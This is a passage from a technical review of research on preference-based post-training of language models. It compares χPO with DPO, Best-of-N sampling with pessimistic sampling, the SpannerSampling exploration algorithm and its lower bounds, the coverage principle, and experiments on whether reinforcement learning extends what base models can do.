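The best policy now satisfies r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant that depends on the prompt. When z is large, it far outweighs log z, so z grows in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially. The ratio z can reach only about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of rewards, whereas KL alone allows exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21, compared with about 485 million under KL alone. The drawback is that a policy under this cap would write the million-to-one proof only about 20 times in a million attempts.

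With a well-chosen β, χPO comes within ε of any given policy π* after about C × log|Π| / ε² preference pairs, where C is the coverage coefficient of π*. For DPO, the number of pairs depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The bound on pairs for χPO still grows exponentially with the reward range. The right β also depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and choosing β without knowing C makes the bound grow with C² rather than C.

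Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has four responses. In the version with 10,000 pairs, half of the base model's answers are a safe response with reward ½, and nearly all the rest are a worthless one. The other two responses each have a probability of 1 in 20,000, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither of these rare responses appears in the data, and the learner may then favor the wrong one. If it does and β = 0.01, DPO would give the worthless rare response almost every time. χPO would give it less than 1% of the time and otherwise nearly always choose the safe response.

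They also trained Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
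| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the standard setup for DPO, the difference is not significant. χPO mainly helps when β is small or training runs too long, though its best result still came at the larger β. The theory also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, good coverage of the best policy is no longer enough, however large the dataset.

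Overoptimization can occur without any training. Best-of-N draws N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, so a larger N gives it more chances to find a good response, but also one that the reward model overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), another paper Foster coauthored, bounds the loss for rewards between 0 and 1 by about C/N + ε√N, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses. With C = 64 and ε = 0.001, the bound is lowest at about N = 1,600, where it is 0.08, and rises to 0.4 at N = 160,000. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the χPO idea to sampling by accepting a response with a probability that rises only linearly with its estimated reward. Its bound is about ε√C, or 0.008 in the example, and for a fixed penalty β, more samples never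 push the loss above the guaranteed level. No method can improve on ε√C by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

In their experiments, the benefit depended on the quality of the reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Best-of-N with N = 8,192 and a weak reward model made the language model Phi-3-Mini about 6% less accurate than it was without selection, while the pessimistic method made it about 1% more accurate. With three larger reward models, the two methods were within about 1.5 points of each other, and many of the differences across all tasks were not statistically significant. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports a compatible result for a softened version of Best-of-N, which favors high-scoring responses but does not always pick them. It finds that ordinary Best-of-N is preferable when the reward model is perfect, and that some softening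 helps when it is not.

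## How much must the base model already know?

XPO's guarantee limits the number of labels regardless of the base model's coverage, but it assumes that the minimisation in every round can be carried out. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi therefore count separately the responses an algorithm submits for feedback and the responses it draws from a model. Every draw takes computing time, even if nobody scores the response, so the number of draws is a lower bound on running time.

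Their results concern linear softmax policies. Each response has a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y), and the policy with parameters θ is

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training changes θ and leaves the features alone, roughly as if a developer froze every layer of a language model except the last. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that post-training a whole network behaves in a similar way. They still regard the extension to general nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important question they leave open.

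The algorithm doesn't know a response's features in advance and learns them only by sampling that response. The permissive version of the framework lets it sample from any policy π_θ, while the strict version lets it sample only from the base model.

### The hidden response

Suppose that one prompt has a single good response, which the base model almost never gives. Finding that response need not take many labels. An algorithm that could inspect the features of every possible response could work out which few are worth scoring. For linear softmax policies, XPO needs only about d²/ε² labels, however poor the base model's coverage.

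The obstacle is finding the response at all. A policy π_θ gives it a real chance only if θ points almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The alternative is to draw from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws, where C is the (worst-case) coverage coefficient. With rewards that vary by at most 1, any algorithm that asks for fewer labels than an eighth of the number of possible responses needs, up to a constant, at least

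min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C }

draws. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, both exponentials are about 72 billion, so a coverage coefficient of a million means about a million draws. At β = 0.05 the middle term is only about 22,000 and sets the limit. Some cap of this kind is unavoidable, because the best policy never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

The bound holds even in the more permissive version of the framework. Without good coverage, an algorithm can therefore still be data-efficient, but no algorithm can be fast on every problem of this type.

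### SpannerSampling

The algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, SpannerSampling, needs only draws from the base model. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the base model. When the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that the stored pairs cover poorly, ask for both rewards, store the pair and move to the next prompt.
2. Fit a reward model, by choosing the θ that best explains the reward differences so far.
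3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the base model and produce another by rejection sampling: draw from the base model, accept the response with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward / β), and otherwise draw again. Ask for both rewards and return to step 2.

The test in step 1 scores a feature difference v as √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where the matrix Σ records the differences stored so far. If v has length 1 and n stored differences point the same way, the score is about 1/√(1 + n). With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm requests labels for about 99 pairs in that direction and then stops. If there are 100 perpendicular directions, it requests labels for about 9,900 pairs, even if the base model produces a billion. Drawing more pairs therefore makes the search more thorough without adding labels.

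As a safeguard, step 3 sets the estimated reward difference to zero in directions that the stored pairs cover poorly. Otherwise, an error in the reward model could favour responses that the base model almost never gives, and rejection sampling could need an enormous number of draws to accept one. The safeguard keeps this number to about C per accepted response.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling needs about d²/(βε) labels when ε is at most β, and about (C/β²) × labels² draws. The label count doesn't depend on the coverage C, and the number of draws grows only in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires. But the other factors in the number of draws are enormous. With just five features, β = ε = 0.05 and C = 1,000,000, the formulas give 10,000 labels and 4 × 10¹⁶ draws. Even after training, each answer takes about C draws from the base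 model. The algorithm also needs C as an input, which a developer would have to guess.

### Why a better loss is not enough

Foster and colleagues call exploration "proper" if every response submitted for feedback is sampled from a policy in the class being trained. XPO is proper because it changes only the training loss and then samples from the resulting policy. Online DPO is also proper, as is any other method that samples from a trained policy in the class, however sophisticated its loss. SpannerSampling is improper because it discards most of its samples before asking for feedback and draws from truncated policies outside the class.

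No proper method can be both data-efficient and fast on all linear softmax problems, even if its running time is allowed to be polynomial in exp(1/β). The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training problem. The goal of the puzzle is to satisfy as many clauses as possible from a list, where each clause requires particular true-or-false values for a few variables. Each informative response represents a clause, and θ represents a choice of values. Unless that choice satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ almost always returns an empty response that carries no information. The method must therefore solve the puzzle approximately before it can explore.

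The proof relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used but unproved assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that make random choices. If the assumption holds, XPO's minimisation step has no efficient general solution, which settles a question that Xie and colleagues had left open. This is again a worst-case result. A real model's features were not built to encode a hard logic problem, and gradient descent on XPO's loss may do well enough in practice.

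### One step at a time

SpannerSampling treats a whole response as a single choice, which can make coverage look very poor. If a good policy gives each token twice the probability that the base model does, the ratio over 30 tokens is 2³⁰, or about a billion. A multi-turn version of the algorithm, MTSS, replaces the whole-response ratio with the largest per-token ratio, which here is 2. It fits a policy for each token position, from last to first, and stores informative partial responses. It must be able to return to a partial response and continue from there, which is easy with text. MTSS can also work in steps longer than a token, such as one lemma in a proof.

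In exchange, the theorem assumes that the best policy has the linear softmax form at every token. Linear rewards do not guarantee this, because the value of a token depends on everything that could follow it. The bound is also much worse in its other factors, and Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### The coverage principle

If speed depends on coverage, the next thing to explain is why pre-training, which only teaches a model to predict text, should provide it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, another paper with Foster as a coauthor, study this with a finer measure than the coverage coefficient. The coverage profile of a trained model π̂, for a distribution π, is

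Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, when y is drawn from π, that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

Smaller values are better. A profile of 0.01 at N = 100 means that 1% of the responses drawn from π are at least 100 times less likely under the trained model.

N corresponds to the number of draws in Best-of-N. Suppose π writes a correct proof 10% of the time, and the trained model makes each of those proofs at most 50 times less likely. One draw from the model then succeeds at least 0.2% of the time, so 1,000 draws include a success at least 86% of the time. If the proofs were a billion times less likely, 1,000 draws would almost never include one of them. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the scores are accurate, Best-of-N does well exactly when the coverage profile is small. With about N draws, its success rate falls short of π's by roughly Cov_N.

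Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y|x) over the training distribution π_D. Up to a constant, this equals KL(π_D ‖ π̂), which can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose a response has probability 1 in 1,000 under π_D and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the response is absent from the training set, in which case the best-fitting model may give it probability zero. The KL is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 at any N above 1, because the model has missed a thousandth of the distribution.

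Chen and colleagues prove a general version for the model that makes the training data most likely. Whenever a model makes a training response N times too unlikely, its log-likelihood on that response is log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this often would fit the data worse than the true distribution, so training would not select it. The resulting bound on Cov_N has no explicit dependence on response length, whereas the KL can grow in proportion to length even for simple models. Part of the bound also shrinks as N grows. The theorem assumes that the model class contains π_D and that training finds the best fit. For ordinary one-pass gradient descent, Chen and colleagues construct linear models whose coverage gets worse with length, and prove that normalising the gradients removes the problem.

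Experiments tested these ideas on small transformers that learned to find paths through artificial graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing among valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not learn to tell which rule a graph followed. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept falling, while coverage first improved and then got worse.

For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two candidate paths has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and five draws include the right path 97% of the time. If it moves to a 90/10 split, its cross-entropy falls to 0.33, but five draws succeed only 94% of the time, because it rarely samples the path for the rarer rule. In the experiment, the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best starting point for Best-of-N with many draws. A tournament picked a better checkpoint by comparing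 how badly each one missed responses that another covered.

In another experiment, the paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps. The final KL grew linearly with path length, but the coverage profile did not. Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out these effects. For a real text corpus, nobody can compute the coverage profile directly, because π_D is unknown. The profile may also be too strict for mathematics, where any sound derivation is acceptable and the model need not cover the particular ones in the data.

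### Exploring with a model's own representations

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applied SpannerSampling's novelty test to real language models. It used the activations of the model's last layer, averaged over the tokens of a response, as features. In the first set of tests, the model wrote thousands of responses to each question, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the one least like those already chosen and passed it to an automatic checker. On four of the tasks, covering mathematics and programming, this improved the checker efficiency of Qwen-2.5-14B by more than 50% compared with random picks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their representations are less informative. The method reduces the number of checks but doesn't save computation, since the model still has to write the whole pool.

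Tuyls and colleagues then added the novelty score as a small bonus to the reward in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Plain GRPO raised the pass@k of Qwen-2.5-7B for small k and lowered it for large k, so the trained model was more reliable but solved fewer problems given many attempts. With the bonus, pass@k at large k matched or exceeded the base model's. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 80 attempts with the bonus matched 256 with plain GRPO. Across the three test sets, the bonus cut the number of attempts needed to match plain GRPO's pass@256 by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4.

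The AIME figure is based on 30 problems, which were also used to select the checkpoint. Tuyls and colleagues also found that responses from the bonus-trained model were less likely under the base model, and they interpret this as a sign that training moved the model beyond what the base model already does. Unusual wording would also make responses less likely, so the pass@k results are better evidence.

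Tuyls and colleagues gave no bonus when all eight responses to a prompt were wrong, because they found that giving one hurt performance. This limits what the method can do for very hard problems. If the model writes a correct proof once in a million tries, a group of eight contains a success about eight times in a million, so the bonus almost never applies in the case that motivates the theory.

### When the target is rare

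In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage directly by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation, with no reward for near misses.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

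Fine-tuning the same four models on the quotation raised their starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and reinforcement learning then brought all four above 92%.

How much a model improves depends on the type of reward as well as its starting success rate. On one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B began at 3.9%, slightly higher than the rate that was enough for the quotation. Training on right-or-wrong rewards raised this only to 10%, while partial credit for intermediate results raised it to 92%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. This experiment only weakly supports that, because a model with a 3.9% success rate already has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. In a harder test, they first trained the model away from the answer until its success rate was 0%. With partial credit, it then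 earned more of the intermediate rewards but still never reached the answer.

Like step-by-step exploration, partial credit breaks an unlikely response into likelier pieces. Clay and colleagues could write an accurate partial-credit scheme because they knew the solution to their one problem. When a trained model judges the intermediate steps, its errors can build up over a long response. Rohatgi, Foster and colleagues proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) that a sampler that sometimes backtracks is more robust to these errors.

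### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Sceptics say that post-training mostly "sharpens" the base model. The term comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025), in which Huang, Foster and colleagues analysed models that train, without outside feedback, on the outputs they themselves rate highest, for example by probability. This training just makes the model readily produce responses that it could previously find by sampling many and choosing among them. It works well only if the base model already gives those responses enough probability.

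*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models when each gets one attempt, but that the base models often catch up when each gets many. Zhao and colleagues found that training amplifies patterns already set by the pre-training data. On the other side, Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could teach them to combine the two. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2026 that applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pre-training checkpoints can raise pass@k at large k as well as small k, whereas fine-tuning on examples first tends to lead to sharpening.

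Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do at the start. Qu tested this on three models with between one and two billion parameters. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (modulo ten). All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% with a single attempt at each.

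Gemma's occasional success on its training problems explains the difference. The training logs record that, before training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward. What it learned from them carried over to test problems it had never solved. Gemma therefore did not need coverage of every problem, as long as it could occasionally solve a related one.

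A small amount of supervised training had a similar effect. After training on 300 worked examples of combined operations, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 97%. The single-attempt score also rose, from 19% to 87%, but sharpening in the narrow sense would have improved mainly that score. These are artificial tasks with an exact checker, and after 64 failures we cannot tell whether the model could never produce the answer or would produce it only very rarely.
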